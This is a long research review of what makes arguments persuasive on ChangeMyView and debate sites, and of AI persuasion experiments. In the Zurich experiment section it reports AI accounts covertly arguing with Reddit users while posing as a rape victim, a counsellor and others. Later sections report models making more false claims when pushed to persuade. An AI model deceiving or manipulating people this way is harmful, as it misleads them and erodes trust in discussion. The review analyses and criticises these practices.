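The types of claim and premise can't distinguish good debaters from average ones at all. Frames, which are the aspects of an issue that a writer emphasises, such as economics, morality or health, do best. But this may partly reflect how much each person wrote, because the frame features include the number of comments that use each frame. One delta in 20 comments is exactly the 5% threshold, so an average debater must have written at least 21 comments, while a good one may have written only ten. Many good debaters therefore had no average debater to match them. Differences in how much people wrote are less likely to explain the 0.72, because poor debaters were plentiful and easier to match.

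Among the elementary units, rhetorical statements have the strongest correlation with a debater's success, but it is negative (−0.19), so debaters who use more of them succeed less often. Egawa and colleagues found a small difference in the same direction between winning and losing replies. Wiegmann and colleagues describe rhetorical statements as the most persuasive type, despite the negative correlation.

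Al-Khatib and colleagues estimated debaters' characteristics from what they had written elsewhere on Reddit. They inferred interests from the forums a person posted in, beliefs from how positively the person wrote about topics with a Wikipedia article, and personality traits from the kinds of words in the person's first 1,000 words. On their newer, length-matched collection, word count predicts deltas correctly only 51.9% of the time, compared with 57.8% for word overlap, 60.5% for traits, and 61.1% for all the personal features together. On the older collection, word overlap is right 70% of the time and traits 61.8%. Personal characteristics therefore outperform word overlap only on the newer collection, where length-matching has removed most of the predictive value of word count.

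A challenger's position in the reply network may also help predict persuasion. Dambanemuya and colleagues built a network of who replied to whom, and measured each challenger's position just before the OP awarded a delta. Successful challengers had sent slightly more replies than matched unsuccessful ones (2.14 against 2.02) and received slightly fewer (1.37 against 1.52). Adding the ratio of replies sent to replies received improved the AUC of their best model by 7.95%, to 0.706. They suggest that successful challengers explore other people's arguments before making their own.

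The timing of the measurement could explain this more simply. Just before a delta, the winner has often posted a comment that the OP is about to answer, so the count doesn't yet include that answer. The loser's comments may have had longer to collect replies. After the delta, winners gained about 2.2 more incoming replies than losers did, which suggests that success attracts attention. Measuring the network at the end of a discussion would therefore mix this consequence of winning with its causes.

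### Separating reputation from text

Challengers with many deltas win more often, but they may simply argue better. Manzoor, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Influence via Ethos*, tried to isolate the effect of the displayed number. An earlier talk, Manzoor (2020), in *Equitable Persuasion in Incentivized Deliberation*, sets out the method for 1,026,201 exchanges between a challenger and an OP, of which 3.5% ended with a delta. It has four parts:

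1. It compares challengers who replied to the same post, so that a challenger gets no credit for choosing OPs who are easy to persuade.
2. It controls for skill, defined as the share of the challenger's earlier exchanges that won a delta, and for how early the challenger replied to the present post.
3. It uses only the differences in reputation that come from the challenger's average place in the queue in earlier discussions. Early replies win more deltas, so two equally skilled people can have different totals because one usually arrived later.
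4. It removes whatever the text can predict. Neural networks use the reply's words and the identity of the post to predict success, reputation, skill, present position and past position. The analysis subtracts each prediction from the true value and keeps the remainder.

The third part makes past position an "instrumental variable", meaning something that changes reputation but should affect present success in no other way. The fourth is known as double machine learning. The networks train on one part of the data and the remainders come from another, so that overfitting doesn't distort the estimate. With Y for success, r for reputation, s for skill, t for present position and a tilde for a remainder, the final regression is

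Ỹ = β₁r̃ + β₂s̃ + β₃t̃ + error

where the regression first replaces r̃ with the part of it that past position, skill and present position predict. The coefficient β₁ is the estimated effect of reputation.

In the 2020 analysis, ten more deltas on display raised the chance of success by 0.91 percentage points, or 26% of the average rate. The published estimate in *Influence via Ethos* is 31%.

The estimate depends on the assumption about past position. People who take longer to organise their replies might habitually arrive later, and would then differ from early arrivals in more than reputation. The text controls might not correct for this. In the 2020 version, the networks receive the words in a reply, drawn from a vocabulary of 4,926, but not their order, so two replies with the same words and different structures give them the same input. The method can therefore separate reputation from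 vocabulary more convincingly than from argument structure.

It is still unclear whether practice makes challengers more persuasive. Manzoor also compared each challenger with their own earlier record and found no significant benefit from having challenged more posts, which agrees with Tan and colleagues. But Wiegmann and colleagues found that average debaters almost doubled their success rate between their first and last comments, while the rate for good debaters stayed about the same.

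### Hiding reputation at random

An experiment avoids the need for an instrumental variable. Manzoor, Jo and Montgomery (2022), in *Status Biases in Deliberation Online*, worked with the forum's moderators to hide the delta counts of a random half of 19,965 challengers between December 2020 and March 2021. The forum's program restored a challenger's count whenever they won another delta, so the researchers ran a script every minute to remove it again.

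| Deltas before the experiment | Challengers | Change in success rate when hidden | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | 18,892 | −0.1 points | 0.56 |
| 10–39 | 844 | +1.2 points | 0.010 |
| 40 or more | 229 | −2.3 points | 0.043 |
| All | 19,965 | −0.1 points | 0.68 |

Hiding reputation made no difference overall, but it raised the success rate of people with a moderate number of deltas by 84% and lowered the rate of those with the most by 41%. Manzoor and colleagues suggest that OPs distrust a moderate count and respect a high one. In support of this, OPs disputed more parts of the replies from low- and moderate-status challengers when they could see the delta count.

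The observational estimate implies that hiding 20 deltas should lower a challenger's success rate by about two percentage points, since ten deltas add about one. In the experiment, the rate rose instead (middle row). The studies cover different years, and the instrumental variable estimate is an average that may not hold at every level of reputation. Still, the experimental results do not fit a steady benefit from each additional delta.

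The p-values for the experiment's subgroups are also too low, because the researchers formed the three groups after seeing how the effect varied across seven narrower ones. Moderate-status challengers changed the OP's view on 5.8% of the posts they challenged, but the reported changes imply an average rate per person of only about 1.4% with the count visible and 2.6% with it hidden. The averages may count people who challenged no posts during the experiment as zeros. If so, hiding the count could have changed the average partly by changing how many people took part.

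Among the 72 challengers with at least 100 deltas, hiding the count hurt those who wrote the longest replies more than it hurt the others. Manzoor and colleagues interpret this as OPs using reputation as a shortcut when there is a lot to read. The evidence is only suggestive, because each quarter of the length distribution had about 18 people and length was not randomly assigned. Still, part of the advantage of long replies may depend on who writes them, which would matter for text models.

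### What the audience already believes

Readers of the same debate can end up on opposite sides, but a model that uses only the text has to make the same prediction for all of them, so their disagreement limits its accuracy. If three voters move towards one side and a fourth moves towards the other, the model can be right about three at most. In *Towards Understanding Persuasion in Computational Argumentation*, Durmus (2021) calculates this limit for tasks on debate.org, where voters record which side they agreed with before and after a debate. In one task, a text-only model could predict correctly for at most 75.35% of voters in political debates and 74.53% across all subjects. In another, the limit was 95.77% across all subjects, so how much the audience matters depends on what the model has to predict.

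The thesis builds on Durmus's 2018 work with Cardie. They represented a voter's prior beliefs by political and religious ideology and by stated positions on issues such as abortion and welfare, then measured how closely these matched each debater's. In debates about politics and religion, these features improved predictions more than linguistic features did.

*Persuasion of the Undecided* (Longpré, Durmus and Cardie, 2019) extended the work to every subject on the site. It analyzed separately the 4,360 cases in which an undecided voter chose a side and the 2,642 in which a voter switched sides. The task was to predict which side had persuaded the voter.

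| Features | Undecided voters | Voters who switched |
|---|---|---|
| More common winning side | 57.4% | 59.4% |
| Audience only | 61.5% | 61.5% |
| Language only | 67.0% | 66.7% |
| Audience and language | 69.0% | 67.2% |

In this study, language features predict better than audience features, and combining the two improves prediction by only two percentage points for undecided voters and half a point for the others. Longpré and colleagues think the difference from the 2018 result comes from the debate topics. A voter's positions on abortion and welfare are informative in a political debate but much less so in a debate about films. The most useful audience feature in both groups was the similarity between the voter's opinions and each debater's, even for voters who called themselves undecided. Every voter in the data changed position, so the results show which side persuades a voter, not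 whether a voter can be persuaded at all.

On ChangeMyView, the OP is the audience, and Al-Khatib and colleagues found that an OP's history helps to predict whether they will change their mind. On the newer collection, traits estimated from past writing gave an AUC of 0.62, compared with 0.52 for the words of the post. This is a large improvement on a task where most models barely beat guessing. No single trait explains the improvement, since the strongest correlation with any of the five standard personality traits was 0.075. The traits are estimated by counting different kinds of words, so they may reflect what a person usually writes about as much as their personality.

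Lukin, Anand and colleagues (2017), in *Argument Strength is in the Eye of the Beholder*, measured personality directly. They gave 637 online workers a ten-item questionnaire, asked for their views on issues such as the death penalty, showed them a text and asked again. The text was either a professional summary of both sides or a short political forum exchange that annotators had rated as strongly factual or strongly emotional. Participants marked their views on a slider from −5 to 5, but the researchers' definition of an entrenched view implies a scale from 1 to 5, so the units below are uncertain.

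| Text | Average change, entrenched readers | Average change, more neutral readers |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced summary | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Factual exchange | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| Emotional exchange | 0.35 | 0.37 |

The balanced summaries changed people's beliefs most, and factual and emotional exchanges did not differ significantly. A balanced summary doesn't push readers in one direction, so these averages presumably measure the size of a change in either direction. If so, careless use of the slider would also count as a change of belief, and the study had no control group to show how much people's answers vary when they read nothing.

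Lukin and colleagues then predicted whether a reader would move strongly towards "no", strongly towards "yes" or not much either way. Adding all five personality traits raised F1 from 0.44 to 0.56 for emotional exchanges, from 0.46 to 0.49 for factual ones and from 0.51 to 0.52 for summaries. Lukin and colleagues conclude that open, conscientious and agreeable people are more convinced by emotional arguments. However, the improvement in F1 shows only that these traits help predict the response, since it would also appear if agreeable people were harder to persuade.

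Controlling for people's initial beliefs can also remove apparent effects of rhetoric. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) relates changes in belief to logos, pathos and ethos, controlling for initial belief. Both in a group of 32 people and in 750 cases from an earlier experiment, logos and pathos had no clear association with persuasion, while ethos, the appeal to credibility, had a negative association (p = 0.048 and p = 0.031). The appeals were not randomly assigned, so persuaders may have turned to credibility when an argument was already going badly.

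### From Reddit to the Supreme Court

If argument structure itself affects persuasion, a model that learns it on one website should be useful on another, even where people use different words. Sudharsan and Pacheco (2025) tested this in *Cross-Domain Persuasion Detection with Argumentative Features*, using ChangeMyView comments, oral arguments before the US Supreme Court, and an Anthropic dataset in which people rated their agreement with a claim before and after reading an argument for it.

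The program splits a text into segments, roughly one per sentence, and labels each as a claim, a premise or neither. It can also add the semantic type, such as logos or interpretation. It inserts these labels as tags before the segments, then trains RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, to classify the text as persuasive, unpersuasive or neutral. "Neutral" covers text that makes no argument, such as a brief "I agree". The table gives F1 scores, including those for Llama 3.1, a larger model that received two examples in its instructions and no further training.

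| Training and tags | ChangeMyView | Supreme Court | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChangeMyView, no tags | 0.570 | 0.311 | 0.292 |
| ChangeMyView, claims and premises | 0.570 | 0.377 | 0.319 |
| ChangeMyView, types as well | 0.561 | 0.331 | 0.344 |
| Supreme Court, no tags | 0.172 | 0.689 | 0.263 |
| Supreme Court, claims and premises | 0.197 | 0.698 | 0.310 |
| Supreme Court, types as well | 0.194 | 0.686 | 0.272 |
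| Llama 3.1, no tags | 0.375 | 0.134 | 0.386 |
| Llama 3.1, claims and premises | 0.389 | 0.100 | 0.335 |

The tags do not improve prediction on ChangeMyView itself, presumably because the model can already learn what it needs from the words. They help when the model is applied to text with different wording. Marking claims and premises improves transfer to Supreme Court data by 0.066, and marking their types as well improves transfer to Anthropic's data by 0.052.

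The scores are still low. The ChangeMyView and Supreme Court samples contain equal numbers of the three classes, so random guessing would give an F1 of about 0.33. On court arguments, the model without tags scores below that, and the model with tags scores only slightly above it. A program that gave every text the same label would have an average F1 of about 0.17. The model trained on court arguments and tested on ChangeMyView scored 0.172, so it may have put nearly every text in one class.

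Several differences between the datasets make transfer difficult. A court argument counts as successful if its side won the case, but the law, the facts or the judges' existing opinions may have decided the outcome. Court arguments are far longer, and the model can process at most 512 tokens (words or parts of words), so it often classifies them from the opening alone. In Anthropic's data, an argument succeeds if it moves a reader from disagreement to agreement, or by at least two points. This dataset has no neutral texts, so every prediction of "neutral" is an error.

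The tags are unreliable outside Reddit. In a check on 60 hand-labelled samples, the program identified claims and premises with an F1 of 0.702 on the court data and 0.564 on Anthropic's data. For semantic types, the scores were 0.368 and 0.230. Sudharsan and Pacheco find this encouraging, because even noisy labels helped and better ones might help more. But the types brought their largest gain on Anthropic's data, where they were least accurate. Most of those labels were probably wrong, so it is hard to credit the improvement to logos and pathos.

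The tags may instead help the model recognise that a text is an argument. This would reduce false predictions of "neutral" and raise F1 on both new datasets without making the model any better at telling persuasive arguments from unpersuasive ones. Scores for each class would show whether this happened. Shuffling the tags within each text would be another test, since a model that benefits from structure should do worse when the tags are in the wrong places. Llama 3.1 did worse on both new datasets with the tags, and without them it scored higher on Anthropic's data than any version of RoBERTa.

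### What an experiment would have to vary

Freeborn and colleagues write that concession and empathy "substantially increase the prospect of belief change". Their data can't establish that concession and empathy cause the increase, since people who concede points may also have better reputations, choose more receptive OPs or know more about the subject. *Estimating Causal Effects of Tone in Online Debates* (2019) addresses the same problem for tone, and describes earlier attempts to adjust for topic, posting time and author. These adjustments only account for differences that researchers have measured, and some differences, such as a challenger's knowledge of a subject, are hard to measure from the data.

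To show that structure itself persuades, an experiment would have to change the structure and hold the content constant. In the library example, one version of the reply could give the survey of visitors without internet before its conclusion, and another could give it afterwards. A third could use the survey to answer the claim that hardly anyone borrows books, which the survey doesn't refute. All three would contain the same evidence in about the same number of words. Researchers would assign the versions to readers at random, hide the author's name and reputation, and record readers' beliefs beforehand to compare the effect on entrenched and undecided readers. They would also need a control group that read something irrelevant, and many topics, because the versions written for a single topic can differ in unintended ways.

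The experiments on reputation and personality fall short of this design. Manzoor and colleagues randomised the display of status but did not vary the arguments, while Lukin and colleagues compared texts that differed in content, length and quality as well as style. *Logos, Ethos, & Pathos*, by Neblo, Esterling and colleagues, describes a field experiment on political discussions intended to separate the effects of arguments, credibility and emotion. That would help to distinguish the effect of the speaker from that of the message, but it would not isolate the effect of the order of claims and premises.

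Measuring the result in deltas would require a large sample. Suppose a better structure raised the success rate from 3.5% to 4.5%, about the size of the estimated effect of ten deltas of reputation. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need around 6,000 replies in each group. If they instead asked readers to rate their beliefs on a scale, and structure shifted the average rating by a fifth of a standard deviation, about 400 readers in each group would be enough.

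## What makes AI-written arguments persuasive

Language models are useful for studying why arguments succeed because researchers can control how long their replies are, how many facts they contain and how quickly they arrive. Models that out-persuade people may do so because they supply more facts or because they arrange their claims and premises better. So far, the experiments give more support to the first explanation, which is also simpler.

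### An undisclosed experiment on ChangeMyView

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich used AI-powered accounts to argue with OPs on ChangeMyView without telling them. Their draft report, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three conditions. In the generic condition, language models received only the post. In the personalised condition, they also received the OP's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from the OP's last 100 posts and comments. In the community-aligned condition, the replies came from a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had won deltas.

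The system handled each new post in five steps:

1. A model filtered out posts that required knowledge of events after 2023.
2. A program assigned the post to a condition at random, balancing topics and reading difficulty.
3. The models for that condition wrote 16 candidate replies.
4. Another model judged the candidates in a knockout tournament.
5. One of the accounts posted the winner after a random delay of at least ten minutes.

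A researcher checked each comment for harmful content. The accounts commented on 1,061 posts, but the analysis leaves out the 583 that were later deleted. The table shows results for the other 478.

| Replies | Share that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| Personalised | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| Community-aligned | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human root replies | 2.7% | 2–3% |

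Personal information made little difference. If the three groups were about equal in size, the personalised replies won roughly two more deltas than the generic ones. Replies from a model trained on winning comments succeeded about half as often as the generic ones, which is surprising if winning comments contain a pattern that a model can learn and reuse. But the generic replies came from a mixture of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, so the choice of models may explain some of the gap.

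### How far the AI accounts outdid people

The AI replies succeeded 3.3 to 6.7 times as often as human ones, but several things make this comparison uncertain. More than half of the posts are missing from the analysis, and posts may be more likely to be deleted when the discussion goes badly. The draft doesn't state whether the human success rate also leaves out deleted posts. The human replies include brief questions and comments the OP may never have read, whereas every AI reply was a developed argument that had been chosen over 15 others. The AI accounts also replied early, although the draft reports that the results held after controlling for timing. It reports no control for length, one of the best simple predictors of a delta.

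Other figures suggest that the advantage was real but smaller. According to The Decoder, the accounts posted 1,783 comments and won 137 deltas, a rate of 7.7%. That is still nearly three times the human rate, even though the total presumably includes follow-up replies and comments on deleted posts. The human rate is also generous in one respect, because it credits a root reply with any delta awarded in the thread below it, even if somebody else won it. In the draft's comparison with people who had posted at least 30 comments in the previous year, the personalised AI replies had a higher success rate than 99% of these users.

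Even a reliable advantage would not show that the AI arguments were better, because some of the accounts invented identities. *META*, by the forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025), lists comments in which the AI posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. These accounts could make up whatever testimony suited the argument, while an honest challenger is limited to their own experience. The draft doesn't compare replies with and without a false identity, so its results can't separate the effect of the reasoning from the effect of the claimed identity.

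### The response to the experiment

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, and the moderators made it public on 26 April. The forum bans undisclosed AI comments, and the moderators wrote that they would have refused permission. They also objected that the researchers had switched from the "values based arguments" in their approved plan to personalised ones without consulting the university's ethics commission again.

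The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it and that disclosure would have made the study impossible. Critics rejected this defence. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen" (Retraction Watch, *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025). Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether the forum could still serve its purpose if users suspected they were arguing with bots.

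The ethics commission formally warned the principal investigator and promised stricter scrutiny of such studies. At first it opposed suppressing the results, which it considered important, and described the risks as minimal. But within days the university announced that the results would not be published, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and said the company was considering legal action.

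### OpenAI's offline test

The moderators contrasted the Zurich experiment with a test by OpenAI that used ChangeMyView posts without involving the forum's users. According to the system card for OpenAI's o1 model, which covers the model's abilities and risks, the company collected posts and "existing persuasive human responses", then prompted models to reply to the same posts. Human evaluators saw a post with either a human or an AI reply and rated the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5, producing 3,000 ratings in all.

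OpenAI reports the result as a percentile, the chance that a random AI reply is rated higher than a random human one. This is the same as AUC except in how ties are treated, so the 80th percentile corresponds to an AUC of 0.80. GPT-3.5 reached the 38th percentile, o1-mini the 77th and o1 the high 80s, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI says its models are more persuasive than 82 percent of Reddit users*. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* places GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini between the 80th and 90th percentiles, below the 95th, which OpenAI would consider clearly superhuman.

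These scores are hard to interpret because it is unclear whether the "persuasive" human responses had won a delta or were simply written to persuade. Beating ordinary replies 80% of the time would be much less impressive than beating replies that won a delta. The evaluators were also bystanders, like the untrained readers in Hidey and McKeown's experiment, so a high rating is weak evidence that a reply would change the OP's mind.

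In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) puts GPT-4o at about the 78th percentile in OpenAI's test and the 98th in the Zurich experiment, and infers that the models were much more persuasive on the real forum. But the two percentiles measure different things, because OpenAI compares individual replies, while the Zurich draft compares the average success of its accounts with the success rates of individual users. Applying OpenAI's method to the Zurich deltas, with ties counted as half a win, would put the generic replies at only the 57th percentile, because most replies on both sides earned no delta.

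OpenAI may no longer use the test. In early 2025, OpenAI's *Deep research system card* again reported scores between the 80th and 90th percentiles, but said the company was reconsidering its approach to persuasion. It noted that real influence also depends on personalisation, distribution and repeated exposure, which a test of single replies does not measure.

### Champion debaters against AI

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides much stronger evidence than either of these comparisons. In four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations, the researchers randomly assigned 6,923 people to chat by text with an AI model, a human persuader or a control chatbot that discussed a neutral subject. Three of the experiments covered ten British policy questions. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100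 before and after a conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person.

The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight paid hours to prepare. Another group had advanced through a four-round persuasion tournament that began with 1,154 people. The professional canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The best performers could win up to £1,000. The table shows how much each group changed people's attitudes compared with the control.

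| Persuaders | Average effect, in points |
|---|---|
| AI models | About 13 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Randomly chosen people | 4.7 |

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated how persuasive individual humans were in their first two experiments, and none of the 318 estimates exceeded the average for AI. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders.

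For the second experiment, 43 returning debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI, read its instructions, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed someone's attitude, and ask what the AI would have written at any point. Their average effect rose by one point, not a significant improvement.

The researchers also restricted some of the AI models to roughly the debaters' speed and message length. This removed the AI's advantage over the coached debaters, leaving a difference of 0.0 points (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

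| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per message | Factual claims per conversation | Points behind unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | About 3 | 6.0 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | About 4.6 | 4.1 |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 | About 12 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 | About 37 | – |

The figures for the debaters' factual claims follow from the reported effect of coaching, an increase of about 1.6 claims or 54%.

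### Volume, targeting and structure

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's advantage to the number of factual claims it makes. They used a program to extract every statement that could be checked against web sources. Most of these statements would serve as premises in an argument. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of factual claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect and was more closely associated with persuasion than word count was. When the researchers restricted the AI, its ratings for strength of argument and for how much people learned each fell by about 12 points, nearly twice as much as its ratings for being enjoyable or understanding.

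This explanation fits some of the results better than others. The unrestricted AI made about three times as many factual claims as the restricted AI and was 4.2 points more persuasive. The restricted AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but was no more persuasive. The debaters therefore seem to have achieved more with each fact, perhaps by choosing better ones or explaining them better. In a regression on all the conversations, humans were 1.4 points more persuasive than AI for the same number of factual claims, though this difference was not quite significant (p = 0.07).

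The phrase "information density" can also mislead, because the unrestricted AI was more persuasive and gave more information in total, but fewer facts per word. Multiplying the average number of turns by the average message length gives about 350 words per conversation for the restricted AI and 1,900 for the unrestricted one. The restricted AI therefore gave nearly twice as many facts per hundred words. The experiment can't show whether extra facts, extra words or faster answers caused the difference in persuasiveness, because the restriction changed all three at once.

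Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three reasons why making more factual claims might be more persuasive. Each claim might add a little to the effect, people might treat the number of reasons as a sign of a strong case, or a longer list might be more likely to include the reason that a particular person finds convincing. The third explanation would connect the number of claims to argument structure. In the library example, an AI that answers all three of the OP's reasons will address the important one without having to identify it, while a human challenger with time for only one point has to work out which reason matters.

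The study compares appeals and style more directly than structure. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders reported relying more on stories, shared values or open questions than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones, and the AI was 6.0 points more persuasive than they were. The AI used fewer hedges and fewer words expressing certainty or emphasis than people did, but controlling for these differences did not reduce its advantage. The study did not record the order of statements or which ones supported or attacked others, so it can't show whether AI models arrange their arguments better than people do.

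The pattern resembles the one in Egawa and colleagues' hand-labelled ChangeMyView replies, where winners used more facts mainly because they wrote more overall. Researchers could use language models to cheaply write the matched replies needed for a controlled test of structure.

### Persuasive facts that aren't true

An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), also found that information was the most effective tool. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) summarises the experiment, in which more than 42,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 language models. The conversations moved attitudes by about ten points on average and were 41% to 52% more effective than single written messages. Instructing models to supply many facts made them more persuasive, while tailoring arguments to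 the person had little effect. Additional training for persuasion mattered more than model size.

The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. In the later experiments, the number of accurate claims explained 75% of the variation in persuasion, less than the total number of claims did. People were poor at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up.

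*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek et al., 2025) tested models that argued for candidates during election campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland. These models also relied on facts and evidence rather than sophisticated psychological techniques, and those supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. A model that predicts persuasion by counting facts or logos premises would score a false statistic as highly as a true one.

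### From paid conversations to elections

People in these experiments agree to read what the AI writes, usually for money. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, calls this "easy-mode persuasion" and argues that it has not carried over to the real world. In the 2026 US midterm elections, campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending, yet in key races Democrats did about four points better than the polls predicted. When one campaign used chatbots to text voters, only 1.7% replied. OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models described five, none of which gained much of an audience among real people.

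The election result is weak evidence, because many things affect how people vote and how accurate polls are. An AI-generated advertisement can't answer objections, so its failure is also weak evidence about chatbots that can. The response rate to the text messages is more informative. If everyone who replied moved by 13 points, as in the experiments, the average across all voters contacted would move by only about 0.2 points. This estimate is probably too high, since most people who replied didn't stay for a long conversation.

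Simon also regards attention as the main obstacle, and cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that includes the cost of reaching people. They estimate that persuading a voter costs $48 to $75 with language models and $100 with traditional campaigning, a useful saving but far from enough to transform politics.

The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 points, which was no longer distinguishable from zero.

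Some evidence goes beyond stated opinions. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser whose firm had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control, the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. Linch objects that giving away part of a small bonus may not resemble ordinary donations. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on the amount donated.

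Tadepalli also suggests that people who volunteer for these studies don't hold their views very strongly. Evidence against this includes the large share of initial opponents who changed sides and an experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, described by Linch, in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%. The reduction was still there two months later.

The Zurich experiment falls between these two extremes. Nobody paid the OPs to read the replies, and the AI competed with human challengers for their attention. But the OPs had asked for counterarguments, unlike most voters who receive a text message. Linch considers the experiment more realistic than most because the accounts lied freely, as a malicious persuader would. Even so, Linch gives more weight to the lack of visible effects in the world, and estimates that current AI is between a typical person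 and a typical professional at persuasion, broadly defined to include building relationships and attracting attention.

A lack of visible effects now doesn't guarantee that they will stay small. In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026), Linch argues that AI could soon exceed the best human persuaders. Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, adds that it might do so without deception, by finding actions that benefit both the AI and the person it is persuading and presenting true evidence for them. The experiments don't test these arguments about future systems. Hackenburg and colleagues identify a more immediate uncertainty about whether repeated conversations sustain or increase the effect of a single one. Many people already choose to talk to chatbots regularly, so in those conversations the AI would not have to win their attention first.

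## Detecting persuasion campaigns

A forum that wants to keep out covert AI persuaders needs a way to find them. Researchers use "persuasion detection" to mean four different tasks: determining whether a text is trying to persuade, whether it will succeed, whether it is manipulative, and whether it comes from an automated or coordinated source. Models trained on deltas predict only whether a text will succeed.

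### Four questions about the same text

In the library example, a resident who cites the survey of visitors without internet is trying to persuade and may well succeed, but isn't being manipulative and acts alone. If an organisation posts the same survey from twenty accounts, pretending that each belongs to a different resident, each reply may be as accurate and persuasive as the first resident's. A model that receives one reply at a time therefore can't distinguish the campaign from the lone resident. An angry neighbour who calls the OP an idiot makes a personal attack, but probably persuades nobody and isn't part of a campaign.

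| Question | Labels a detector would need |
|---|---|
| Is the text trying to persuade? | Readers' judgements of its purpose |
| Will it succeed? | Deltas, votes or measured changes of belief |
| Is it manipulative? | Expert labels for techniques and fallacies, and checks of the facts |
| Is the source automated or coordinated? | Accounts from confirmed campaigns, and ordinary accounts for comparison |

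Hoang and colleagues call their work persuasion detection and suggest using it to find influence campaigns. But their model learned only which of two replies won a delta, so an honest reply and one with an invented statistic would have the same label if both had won. Dambanemuya and colleagues are more cautious, writing that they don't know whether their findings apply to discussions without mutual trust and honesty, where a campaign would probably operate.

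### False alarms when success is rare

In the discussions that Dambanemuya and colleagues analysed, 3,098 of 283,751 comments (1.09%) won a delta from the OP. At a rate this low, even a detector that flags 80% of winning comments (its sensitivity, or recall) and ignores 80% of the others (its specificity) would have poor precision. The table shows its expected results for 100,000 such comments.

| | Won a delta | Won no delta | Total |
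|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 872 | 19,782 | 20,654 |
| Not flagged | 218 | 79,128 | 79,346 |
| Total | 1,090 | 98,910 | 100,000 |

Only 872 of the 20,654 alarms are correct, or about 4%. That is nearly four times better than choosing comments at random, but a moderator who spent one minute on each alarm would need 344 hours to check them all. For half of the alarms to be correct at the same sensitivity, the specificity would have to rise from 80% to about 99.1%. The example is also optimistic, because a detector this accurate would typically have an AUC of about 0.88, compared with 0.821 for Hidey and McKeown's best model.

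Better accuracy wouldn't make this detector useful for moderation, because the comments it correctly flagged would be the ones ChangeMyView exists to encourage. Manipulation or coordination would be a more suitable target, but if it is rare, most of the flags would still be false. Moderators could use the scores to decide what to check first, but automatic removal would mostly punish innocent people.

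### Detecting the attempt to persuade

*Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (Modzelewski, Golik et al., 2026) tests whether language models can recognise persuasive text, and whether this is harder when a language model wrote it. For English, the study used 500 persuasive and 500 non-persuasive texts from each of three collections: news articles, posts by diplomats and government authorities on X, and ChangeMyView. Four language models from 2024 and 2025 then produced new versions of the persuasive texts by paraphrasing them, making the persuasion subtler, making it stronger, or writing freely from a one-sentence summary. The same four models served as detectors, with instructions to answer "no" when unsure. The table shows the range of their F1 scores.

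| Persuasive texts | News | Diplomats' posts | ChangeMyView |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human originals | 0.74–0.76 | 0.75–0.76 | 0.62–0.67 |
| AI paraphrases | 0.70–0.76 | 0.74–0.75 | 0.64–0.67 |
| AI, subtler | 0.40–0.65 | 0.50–0.67 | 0.49–0.63 |
| AI, stronger | 0.80–0.82 | 0.76–0.81 | 0.67–0.68 |
| AI, from a summary | 0.81–0.90 | 0.77–0.87 | 0.68–0.71 |

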